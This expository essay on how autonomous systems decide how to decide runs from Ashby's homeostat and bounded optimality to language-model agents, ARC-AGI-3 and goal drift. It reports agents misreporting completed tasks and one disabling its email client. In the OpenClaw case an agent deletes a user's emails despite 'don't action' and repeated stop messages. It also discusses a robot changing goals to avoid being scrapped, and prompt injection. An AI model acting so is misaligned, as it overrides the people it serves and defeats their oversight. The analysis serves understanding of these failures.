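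The second loop searches blindly, which is a serious weakness. Each new setting differs from the last, but there is no reason to expect it to be better. If one setting in ten works, the machine needs about ten trials, which a plane might not survive, and if one in 100,000 works, it needs about 100,000. The threshold must also be set so that the machine starts changing its settings before the deviation does permanent damage. Ashby chose the threshold and made the centre the position to return to, and the machine cannot change either.

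### What a minute of thinking is worth

The homeostat changes its settings whenever a deviation is large enough, without weighing the drawbacks. A more capable system could compare them with the likely benefit of the change. Tolpin, Shimony and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe this as an object-level decision about which action to take in the outside world and a metalevel decision about which computations to do first. They trace the idea to James Matheson, who in 1968 applied a theory of the value of information to computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it further around 1990 and used it to control the search in a program that plays the board game Othello.

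Russell and Wefald's central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

Suppose the robot at the barrier already knows a 12-minute detour. It could search for a faster one, with a 0.3 chance of finding a 6-minute route. If the search fails, it takes the known detour.

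- Average travel time after the search: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.2 minutes.
- Expected improvement: 12 − 10.2 = 1.8 minutes.
- Value if the search takes one minute: 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 minutes.
- Value if the search takes two minutes: 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 minutes.

The one-minute search is therefore worthwhile and the two-minute search is not. The robot will still lose a minute in 70% of its searches, so someone who watched one of these might wrongly conclude that it had decided badly.

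A computation is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. If the robot has to take the known detour whatever it finds, even a ten-second search wastes time. Judging each computation on its own is therefore risky. Suppose the one-minute search consists of thirty seconds loading the basement map and thirty seconds looking for a route on it. Loading the map does not by itself change what the robot does, so it seems to have a value of −0.5 minutes, and a robot that looked only one step ahead would never start the search. The definition avoids this error by including the computations that would follow.

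The calculation above also treats every minute as equally important, which is wrong for a blood sample that expires. Suppose that what matters most is whether the sample arrives in time, that the travel times are exact, and that the search takes one minute. The best response then depends on how long the sample has left:

| Time left | Best response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes or more | Search | The sample arrives in time either way, and searching saves 0.8 minutes on average |
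| 12 to 13 minutes | Take the known detour now | It arrives in time; after a search, it would be late with probability 0.7 |
| 7 to 12 minutes | Search | The known detour is too slow, so the search is the only chance of saving this sample |
| Under 7 minutes | Fetch a fresh sample | Even the faster route would be too slow |

A designer might have expected a robot to think less as time runs out. Here it should search when it has plenty of time and again when it is nearly too late, but not in between. In the third row, even a two-minute search would be worthwhile if more than eight minutes were left. (If the ward can supply fresh samples quickly, going back might be better than a 0.3 chance.)

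### The regress, and how designers stop it

The robot has to estimate the figure of 0.3. If it spent 48 seconds working out whether the one-minute search was worthwhile, it would use up the whole expected gain of 0.8 minutes. It could first estimate whether that estimate was worth making, but this would take time too, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian compare several standards of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the best expected outcome. Such an agent exists only in trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. One could also require the agent to choose its computations optimally,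 but Russell and Subramanian note that this is often harder than choosing the action.

Their solution is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. It may decide badly in a particular case, as long as no program that avoids the mistake would do better overall. The robot's designers compare the programs beforehand, so the robot only has to run the one they chose, without proving that it is bounded-optimal.

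For example, designers could estimate the chance of a faster route from past deliveries, use it to work out the four rows of the table of remaining times, and store them in the robot. The robot would then choose how to decide by following a rule that people worked out for it. Looking up a row takes almost no time, so the robot has nothing left to deliberate about.

Russell and Subramanian prove that certain programs are bounded-optimal for a simple class of machines, and they illustrate the results with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. I think it would be much harder to prove this for a hospital robot, because the best program depends on which situations the robot will meet and how often. In an open environment, nobody can list every situation, let alone say how often each will occur.

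Designers mostly use cruder methods. An "anytime" algorithm produces an answer almost at once and improves it for as long as it runs, so interrupting it does little harm. Another method is to stop at the first answer that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The robot could keep the 12-minute detour in reserve, search for at most a minute, and stop early if it finds a route under 8 minutes. Such approximations stop the regress, though Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that they are optimal.

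### Bold and cautious agents

A plan can also go out of date while the agent is carrying it out, so the agent has to decide how often to stop and reconsider. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) studied this kind of decision by building a simulated robot and environment, both of which they could adjust. They expected the best way of controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

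Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simplified version. Holes appeared on a grid and later disappeared, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. Its effectiveness was the share of available points it scored. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long the agent took to make a plan.

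When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent much of their time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents could do better when it changed quickly, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Slower planning favoured the bold agents, because each reconsideration took longer.

A rough calculation for the delivery robot shows how the two factors interact. Suppose it reconsiders its route every T minutes, each reconsideration takes c minutes, and its plan goes out of date r times per minute on average. Reconsidering takes up a share c/T of its time. When a plan goes out of date, the robot follows it for another T/2 minutes on average, which wastes a share of about rT/2. The total, c/T + rT/2, is smallest when

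T = √(2c/r)

If reconsidering takes 0.1 minutes and the plan goes out of date once every 20 minutes, the robot should reconsider every 2 minutes. If the hospital changes four times as fast, the interval falls to 1 minute. If reconsidering instead takes four times as long, the interval rises to 4 minutes.

Agents can often do better by reconsidering when something relevant happens instead of at fixed intervals. The robot's laser detects a barrier straight ahead with almost no extra computation, so the robot doesn't have to stop to check whether its path is blocked. But the laser can't detect a closure two floors down, so the robot still needs a rule for when to check for events like that.

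*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model agents also do best when they plan neither too often nor too rarely. A model played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched a partly hidden network of points. In different runs, it wrote a plan at every step, at longer intervals such as every second, fourth or eighth step, or never. In both environments, an intermediate frequency clearly beat both planning at every step and never planning.

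Paglieri and colleagues attribute the worse results of constant planning to instability. A new plan may conflict with the previous one, so an agent that keeps replanning may switch between subgoals or backtrack. Delay cannot explain the results, because both environments pause while the model thinks. The formula above leaves out instability, and including it would make the best interval longer.

They then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. It learned first from 1,024 games played by the larger model, then through reinforcement learning with a penalty for the length of each plan. It learned to write a plan, follow it, and replan when necessary. It needed less experience than a similar model trained without plans and reached the game's harder achievements more consistently.

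### Goal-driven autonomy

Replanning changes the route but keeps the goal. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, present an agent called ARTUE that can also change what it is trying to achieve. Goal-driven autonomy is their name for the general scheme, which works like this:

1. **Expectation.** Along with a plan, the software predicts what the agent should observe as it carries the plan out.
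2. **Discrepancy.** It compares the predictions with the actual observations.
3. **Explanation.** If they differ, it looks for a hidden fact that would account for the difference.
4. **New goal.** It forms a goal that suits the explanation.
5. **Choice among goals.** It compares the new goal with those the agent already has and selects which to pursue.

Suppose the delivery robot expects a clear corridor, but its laser detects a flat surface. The surface might be a maintenance barrier or a fire door that has closed automatically. A robot that only replans would look for a way round in either case. A robot with goal-driven autonomy could form the goal of reporting the barrier, which can wait until after the delivery. If it concluded that there was a fire, it could form the goal of keeping out of the escape routes, which is more urgent than delivering the sample.

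Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a Navy training simulation, and report that it performed well and that each component was necessary. In later experiments with the Navy simulation and a strategy game, the same researchers found that goal reasoning did better than both planning once and replanning for the original goal. All the scenarios hid some facts from the agent, and the most successful behaviour involved responding to those hidden facts. The advantage might therefore be smaller where the agent can see everything that matters.

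A planner may not need a separate component for goals. Software for a simulated Navy ship modeled what possible adversaries might do and chose actions accordingly. The ship began to patrol around the cargo ships it was protecting, although nobody had programmed it to patrol. It also in effect switched goals after unexpected events, while its overall objective stayed the same.

ARTUE's designers still determine its final goal, at least indirectly, because they write the rules that specify which situations call for which goals and how important each goal is. ARTUE can adopt a goal that nobody gave it for that mission, but only if the rules provide for it. The program doesn't need a line that states the final goal, because the rules and their rankings together express what the designers considered worth doing. If the hospital robot fetches a fresh sample under such a rule, it has changed its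 assignment to serve a purpose that people had already built in.

### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that a rational agent would normally protect its final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. It has three premises:

- A rational agent has a well-defined final goal.
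- It judges every possible action, including a change of goal, by the final goal it has now.
- If it changes its final goal, it will do less to achieve the old one.

The agent will therefore not choose to change its final goal. Suppose the delivery robot's final goal is to deliver as many samples as possible, and it delivers 40 a day. It considers switching to the goal of keeping the corridors clear, and predicts that it would then deliver 5 a day. It rejects the change because 5 is worse than 40 by its current goal. It would achieve the new goal very well, but clear corridors have no value under its current goal.

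The third premise has exceptions, as Bostrom recognises. If the hospital were going to scrap every robot whose only final goal was to deliver samples, this robot might deliver more samples by replacing that goal with one the staff trusted.

The finality argument gives reason for both fear and hope. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the final goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into paper clips. But if people managed to give such a machine the goal of serving humanity, the same argument suggests it would keep that goal too.

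Totschnig first considers two familiar objections to the argument and finds them inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate aims, but a defender can reply that evolution left people with a jumble of drives and no well-defined final goal. The second is that the ability to reconsider one's aims seems to be a mark of intelligence, but this may be true only of human intelligence.

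His main objection is to the assumption behind the premises that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He argues that the meaning of a goal depends on that understanding. If a machine making paper clips has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it, what it does next depends on whether it still considers the objects it makes to be paper clips. More precise wording would not remove the problem, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. We would have the same difficulty with an old instruction about "phlogiston", a substance chemists once believed was released in burning.

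Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects whether it accepts a goal as valid. In his view, an agent with general intelligence would understand that it has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports that goal, and it would drop a goal that it found to have no such support. He considers four possible sources of values: the objective world, reason, evolution, and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal in each case, once it finds values in the relevant source.

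The argument about meaning is fairly convincing, but it doesn't refute the finality argument by itself. Bostrom accepts that an agent would have to learn what a goal such as "serve humanity" means. The two sides differ over whether a new interpretation counts as a new goal. This may not matter much for predicting the agent's behaviour, since a machine that reinterprets its goal can be just as surprising as one that replaces it.

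In the dispute over validity, Totschnig assumes that an agent will lose its reason to pursue a goal if it finds no justification for it. On Omohundro and Bostrom's view, a machine could understand every argument against making paper clips and still make them, because nothing in the way it evaluates actions gives those arguments any weight. Totschnig would need to show that a generally intelligent agent would be moved by such arguments as well as understand them. His comparison with people doesn't settle this, because something other than intelligence might make people respond to reasons.

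If an agent dropped its goal after finding it groundless, a defender of the finality argument could say that the agent's real final goal had always been to pursue whatever was justified. Defenders could redescribe almost any change of goal this way. No counterexample could then refute the argument, but it would no longer help predict which goals a particular machine will keep.

It is also unclear how many actual systems meet the first premise. The CoinRun agent, for example, had learned two different substitutes for the coin, so it had no single well-defined goal to protect. And an agent that meets all three premises can still change its goal by accident. Its model of the world is imperfect, so it may take an action without foreseeing that the action will alter its goal. Further training can alter the goal from outside as well. (Unintended goal change in language-model agents is a separate,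 practical problem.)

Totschnig claims only that a machine could in principle change its final goal for reasons of its own. He thought the systems of 2020 were too limited to do so. A self-driving car, for example, could learn nothing outside road traffic that might lead it to question its purpose. This argument is less convincing for today's large language models, which have learned about ethics and AI itself, but such knowledge does not show that a model would act on a reason to change its goal.

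### Are second-order rules only more program?

One could object that none of these systems really decides how to decide, because its second-order decisions are just another part of the program. The robot's table of remaining times is just four more rules, the homeostat's second loop is a relay and a switch, and ARTUE gets its new goals from rules that people wrote.

This is correct as a description of what the machines are made of, and Ashby makes the same point about the homeostat. If the description includes the switch positions, the machine's present state completely determines what it does next, but to someone watching only the magnets, it seems to change its behaviour spontaneously. Ashby uses this to reconcile two views of living things. People who consider them strictly determined are describing the whole system, while people who consider them capable of spontaneous change are describing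 only the part that is easy to see.

One could write out the homeostat's behaviour, like a planner's, as a single policy, so an ordinary program could produce the behaviour we call "second-order".

"Second-order" describes what part of a system does. The homeostat's switch acts on the connections between the magnets, and the robot's time limit acts on the search for a route. Removing the second-order part makes a practical difference once something makes the original settings wrong. Until then, a homeostat behaves the same with or without its switches. Without them, it is much like the automatic pilot, which keeps making the same mistake when the ailerons are connected backwards.

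The distinction also affects how much designers have to specify. According to Ashby, making an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable requires at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters, while a machine built on the homeostat's principle would need only about six specifications. He had to supply a range of settings and a test for rejecting bad ones, but he didn't have to know which setting would work when two magnets were joined by a fibre. However, tests at one setting are weak evidence of how the machine will behave at the other 390,624.

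Second-order decisions can be simple and easy to predict. "Call a porter after three failed attempts" is a decision to stop planning and delegate, and anyone who reads the rule knows when the robot will do it. In the language model that Paglieri and colleagues trained, the network that chooses the moves in the game also determines when to plan, by starting its output with either a plan or an action. No written rule specifies when it will plan, so the researchers have to run the model to find out.

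## Language-model agents that plan at run time

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a file, send an email or move a robot. In a language-model agent, ordinary software runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results to the model. The system that Paglieri and colleagues trained to play Crafter was a small example.

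*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) defines this kind of autonomous agent as one that keeps its state between interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. A simple chatbot has no tools or lasting state. A system that looks up documents before answering can include what it finds in its answer but cannot act on that information.

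### One pass through the loop

Suppose the hospital puts a language-model agent in charge of the delivery robot. The agent has four tools, which fetch a floor plan, drive the robot to a named place, call a lift and send a message to staff. When the robot stops at the barrier, one pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

1. The software assembles one long text. It contains the hospital's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task (deliver the sample by 15:10), a record of the trip so far, and the latest observation, which is that a barrier blocks the corridor.
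2. The model writes some reasoning, for example that the basement passage may lead to the laboratory and that a floor plan would show whether it does. (Whether such text reflects how the model really reaches its choice is a separate problem.)
3. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Here it requests the floor plan of the basement.
4. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the tool and adds the floor plan to the record.
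5. The agent may save a note, such as "east corridor shut today", in a file that will outlast the trip.
6. The software sends the longer text back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished, or when the software reaches a limit on time or steps.

Because the model's parameters are usually frozen, whatever the agent finds out during the trip has to be in the text. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the text gets too long, the software may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction.

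Let cₜ be the text that the model M receives at step t, aₜ the action it writes, and oₜ₊₁ the result. Then, leaving out any randomness,

aₜ = M(cₜ) and cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where f is the software that updates the text. A policy can in general depend on every observation since the start, but this one depends only on what f has kept. If a summary leaves out the rule that robots must stay out of the isolation ward, the model will choose its next route as if nobody had mentioned it, unless the software supplies the rule again from somewhere else.

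OpenClaw is a popular program for running such agents. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project, under the name Clawdbot. It lets people control their own computers by messaging it through apps such as WhatsApp. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it stores instructions and memories. Several text files hold the agent's operating instructions, its personality and details about the user, and the software inserts them into the model's input on every turn. Other files hold long-term memories and daily logs, which the agent can search. Before compaction, the software prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all these files, including its operating instructions.

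OpenClaw can also start the loop without receiving a message. Every 30 minutes by default, it prompts the agent to go through a checklist, and users can schedule tasks for particular times. An agent could pursue a goal for days by adding steps to its own checklist. Shapira and colleagues ran several agents for two weeks in early 2026 and found that they rarely or never did this. The agents kept asking people for detailed instructions, even when their operators had told them to act autonomously. The scheduling features were faulty for part of the study, but the researchers saw the same pattern after fixing them.

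In several cases, the agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Feeding results back to the model helps only if the agent requests the right ones. An agent that sends the robot to the laboratory and checks only its position will learn that the robot has arrived, but not whether anyone has taken the sample out.

### Workflows and agents

Two systems can use the same model and tools but differ in what determines the order of the steps. In a workflow, programmers fix the order in code. A workflow for invoices might call the model to extract the amount and due date, call it again to compare the invoice with the purchase order, and then file the invoice if the two match or send it to a clerk if they don't. The model may write something unexpected in either call, but it cannot add a third call or skip the clerk.

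An agent told to settle the same invoice chooses its own next step. It might search old emails, find that the supplier has changed its bank details, and write to the supplier to ask why. It might also pay the wrong account. Foster points out that workflow software is designed on the assumption that people know the flow of control in advance, so responsibility for that flow lies outside the component that does the work. An agent takes on much of that responsibility along with the work.

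Workflows have the same weakness as the finite-state machine that drove the robot up to the barrier. If a supplier sends a complaint that looks like an invoice, the workflow processes it as an invoice, because its programmers provided no other steps. Workflows also share the finite-state machine's advantage that anyone can read the code and list the possible sequences of steps.

Programmers can often combine agents and workflows. For example, they can let an agent investigate an invoice freely but write code that requires a clerk's approval before any payment. An agent can also behave much like a workflow if it works through a detailed checklist every half hour, though nothing forces the model to follow the checklist. Shapira and colleagues found that getting their agents to act on their own was more like traditional programming than one might expect, with instructions in ordinary language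 instead of code.

### Generating a policy instead of executing one

Foster argues that language-model agents differ from earlier autonomous systems because they generate policies, while most earlier systems execute policies that people have already written. His main example of a system that executes a policy is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps software running across a group of computers. When the observed state differs from the desired state, the operator applies a known sequence of corrections. It works without supervision, but its developers decided in advance which actions it would take in response to which observations.

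A language-model agent works out a new course of action after it receives a goal in ordinary language. Foster calls this "open-ended policy generation". "Policy" here means a way of handling one task, which the agent may revise after every result. This is looser than the mathematical definition, under which the model and its loop already form one policy.

One of Shapira and colleagues' agents, for example, faced a conflict over confidential information in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client, without properly checking that the information was gone. Presumably nobody had listed this as a possible response.

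Foster arranges systems on a scale with four points, each of which leaves more of the behaviour to run time. The delivery robot could be at any of them:

| Point on the scale | What people supply beforehand | The robot at an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Every response | Stops, waits two minutes and sounds a tone |
| Parameterised policy | A formula with adjustable numbers | Slows in proportion to the free space ahead |
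| Planner or synthesiser | A model of states, actions and goals | Marks the corridor as shut and searches for another route |
| Open-ended policy generator | A general-purpose model, tools and permissions | Reads a porter's message about wet resin, asks how long it takes to dry, and chooses between waiting and a detour |

His definition covers only the far end of this scale. It requires an agent to have a goal, a policy generator, a memory and an interface to its environment. This excludes language models without memory, Kubernetes operators and robots that follow a set path. The definition is much narrower than those that count a thermostat as an agent.

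Foster accepts the objection that all this is just planning. NASA's Remote Agent worked out its own plans from goals aboard a spacecraft in 1999, and programs on the ground had done so long before. But he argues that engineers had to give every such planner an explicit model of its states, actions and goals, which language-model agents often lack for their tools and surroundings. What they know may be incomplete, discovered along the way, or implicit in the language model. The hard problem for a planner is searching within its model, but a language-model agent also has to work out, while acting, which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action can be undone.

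The planner had no way to record the wet resin. No engineer has given the language-model agent an entry for resin either, but it has learned from a great deal of text about floors, glue and wheels. If the porter writes that the resin by the lift is still tacky, the agent may conclude that the robot should stay away. It may instead conclude that the robot can cross slowly, and there is no written model that anyone could use to show that this is a mistake.

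### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Foster calls his scale a continuum, although he also describes policy generation as "the key distinction". It is reasonable to regard the difference as one of degree because, as he concedes, an agent's tools, interfaces, permissions and computing power all limit what it can do. An agent with four tools can combine them in new ways, but it cannot use a fifth unless somebody provides one or lets it write code.

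Some systems fall between Foster's last two points. The household robot of Xiao and colleagues plans with an explicit model but uses a language model to identify facts and terms that might be missing. Even Remote Agent had to query the navigation software for its list of asteroids. Foster seems to exaggerate the gap when he describes autonomous spacecraft as following mission plans with predefined branches. Remote Agent did not work that way, as he acknowledges in his reply about planning.

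The best argument for a difference in kind is that an engineer can't check a language-model agent's plan the way an engineer could check Remote Agent's. Remote Agent's model recorded how much power the engine draws, so an engineer could check whether a plan exceeded the available power. No comparable document states what must be true before an agent writes to a supplier, or what changes afterward. Foster observes that people who want to verify an agent before deployment have to examine the system that generates its policy, because the particular policy doesn't exist yet.

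Engineers can restore some of these checks. For example, the hospital could list the rooms that robots must not enter and have ordinary code reject any command to drive into one. This approach would not work for resin. A system can therefore have a written model for some of its actions and none for others, which suggests a difference of degree. For any single action, though, having a written description of its effects makes a large practical difference.

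### ARC-AGI-3

Foster's argument concerns how these agents produce behaviour, not how well they cope with something new. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests that ability with turn-based games, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of at most five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo its last move.

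Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, which object it controls or what counts as winning. At launch, the prompt was "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", plus instructions on how to reply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The agent has to experiment, work out the rules, infer the aim and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and the later ones require the player to combine what it has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten solved completely.

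The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the score for the level is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap of 115%. An agent that needs 100 actions where a human needs 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose an agent matches the human on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

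(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15, or 40%, here. The final score is the average over all games.

An agent can therefore complete a level in every game and still score very low. The testers stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. An agent that finished only the first level of every game, each just within this limit, would score (1/5)² / 15, or about 0.3%.

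When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on an adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72%, presumably on an adapted setup. Smaller models remain far behind, with Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in the same list.

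| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (presumably) |

GPT-6 Astra finished the games and, on the adapted setup at its highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once they have worked out a game's rules, the best models now tend to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

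The agent's notes and programs partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. In another setup, which let it run code, it wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for finding a path, one for combat, one for moving patrols and one that compared its predictions with what it observed. In effect, the agent built the kind of model that engineers had to write for Remote Agent, then used it to plan.

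Developers could also raise scores by training a model on many similar games, which would reduce the need to adapt. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. It cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. This makes high scores better evidence of adaptation, though developers could still have trained models on invented games in the same general style.

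### What the setup contributes

The software around a model is often called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. Across the games it solved on both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens on the adapted one, presumably because it had to work out much less of the same material again on each turn.

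OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game that GPT-5.6 Sol solved completely with retained reasoning and compaction, although no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. The Decoder reports that the same model had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without provider-specific features keeps the comparison fair.

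The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. The same two settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, leaving it far below GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, so much of the difference must come from the model.

The contents of a harness also matter. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Retained reasoning, by contrast, contains no hints about any game and only lets the agent build on its own earlier work. Since an agent consists of a model and the loop around it, it seems fair to credit the agent with the adapted score. The standard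 score is still informative because it also depends on how well the model chooses what to write down.

Sources also disagree about which ability holds the weaker systems back. The foundation took the 97.1% as proof that models can perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. A low total score alone does not identify the cause, which could be bad perception, memory or planning.

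### What closed games leave untested

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI-3 games, like real-world tasks, require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. ARC Prize has since acknowledged that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

The games are unfamiliar to the player, but they are not open environments. Their designers wrote every rule and tested levels by using software to map the states a player could reach. Nobody could map an inbox this way, even though an inbox is much more familiar. The games also pause while the agent reasons, and the score counts only its actions. A blood sample keeps ageing while the hospital's agent reasons, so that agent would have to weigh the benefit of more reasoning against the delay.

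Every game has a correct goal, and the level ends when the agent achieves it, so the agent can test its guesses about what the goal is. An agent managing an inbox gets no such signal. If it deletes 400 emails, the empty inbox looks the same whether it did the job well or badly.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also have no owner who permits some moves and forbids others, and they reward an agent for finding a goal that nobody has stated. But someone who asks an agent for suggestions about her email needs it to keep to the goal she stated and only make suggestions.

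### Changed goals, forgotten constraints and misread instructions

When an agent does something other than what its user asked, people may say that its goal has "drifted", a word that can cover three different failures. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital's robotic agent to wait for her signature and then take a sample to the laboratory, but the robot leaves without the signature.

The agent may still have the nurse's instruction and be able to explain it correctly, but have begun to act on another goal, such as keeping the ward's shelf clear. It may instead have forgotten a constraint because a summary included the delivery but omitted the signature requirement. Or it may have misread the instruction, taking "my signature" to mean the initials already on the label.

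| Failure | Is the instruction still in the model's input? | Can the agent explain it correctly? | What should correct the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Yes | Yes | Removing whatever introduced the other goal |
| Forgotten constraint | No | No | Repeating the instruction |
| Misread instruction | Yes | No | Explaining what it means |

These failures can overlap. A language-model agent's goal for a task is usually text in its input, so a bad summary can change the goal as well as drop a constraint. The agent can then lose its goal without ever considering whether to give it up, unlike the agent in Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which protects its final goal. This also differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the unintended goal comes from training.

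### Experiments on goal drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) deliberately induced goal drift by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives during a long task. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the input as the input got longer.

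This suggests that the agent is continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. The goal may take up one sentence, while the record of those actions keeps growing. If the last fifty actions served another objective, continuing the pattern means serving that objective again. This differs from forgetting the goal after a bad summary, because the instruction is still in the input.

In 2026 stock-trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, otherwise steady models drifted when given a weaker agent's record, which fits this explanation. Both studies set up the conflict on purpose, so they show that drift can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

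Text from outside can also change what an agent pursues. A model processes an email or a web page in the same way as its user's instructions, so nothing in the system's structure separates an observation from a command. Foster calls this problem "control-data ambiguity". Attackers exploit it by hiding instructions in outside text, a technique known as prompt injection.

Memory can make an accidental change to an agent's goals permanent. Suppose an OpenClaw agent clears an inbox once, at its user's request, and adds "keep the inbox under fifty messages" to its operating instructions. The software will include that line on every later turn, so a single job will become a standing goal without an attacker or further training. Foster asks whether an observation may alter an agent's goal or only its beliefs about how to reach it.

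### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots, which show a command to discard all emails from before 15 February except those on a list to keep.

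Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., beginning with a question about what was going on and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the processes there, after the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

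Yue explained that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction. If she is right, the main problem was a lost constraint, because the agent was still sorting the inbox but no longer had the condition that it should wait. The summary may also have changed the goal, since she had asked only for suggestions.

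Her explanation fits the way OpenClaw works, but she had not traced the whole cause. Before the incident, she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have made the agent more likely to act without her. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction, but it could have based this admission on her complaints, which were in the conversation by then. The admission therefore doesn't show that her instruction was in the model's input while the agent was deleting emails.

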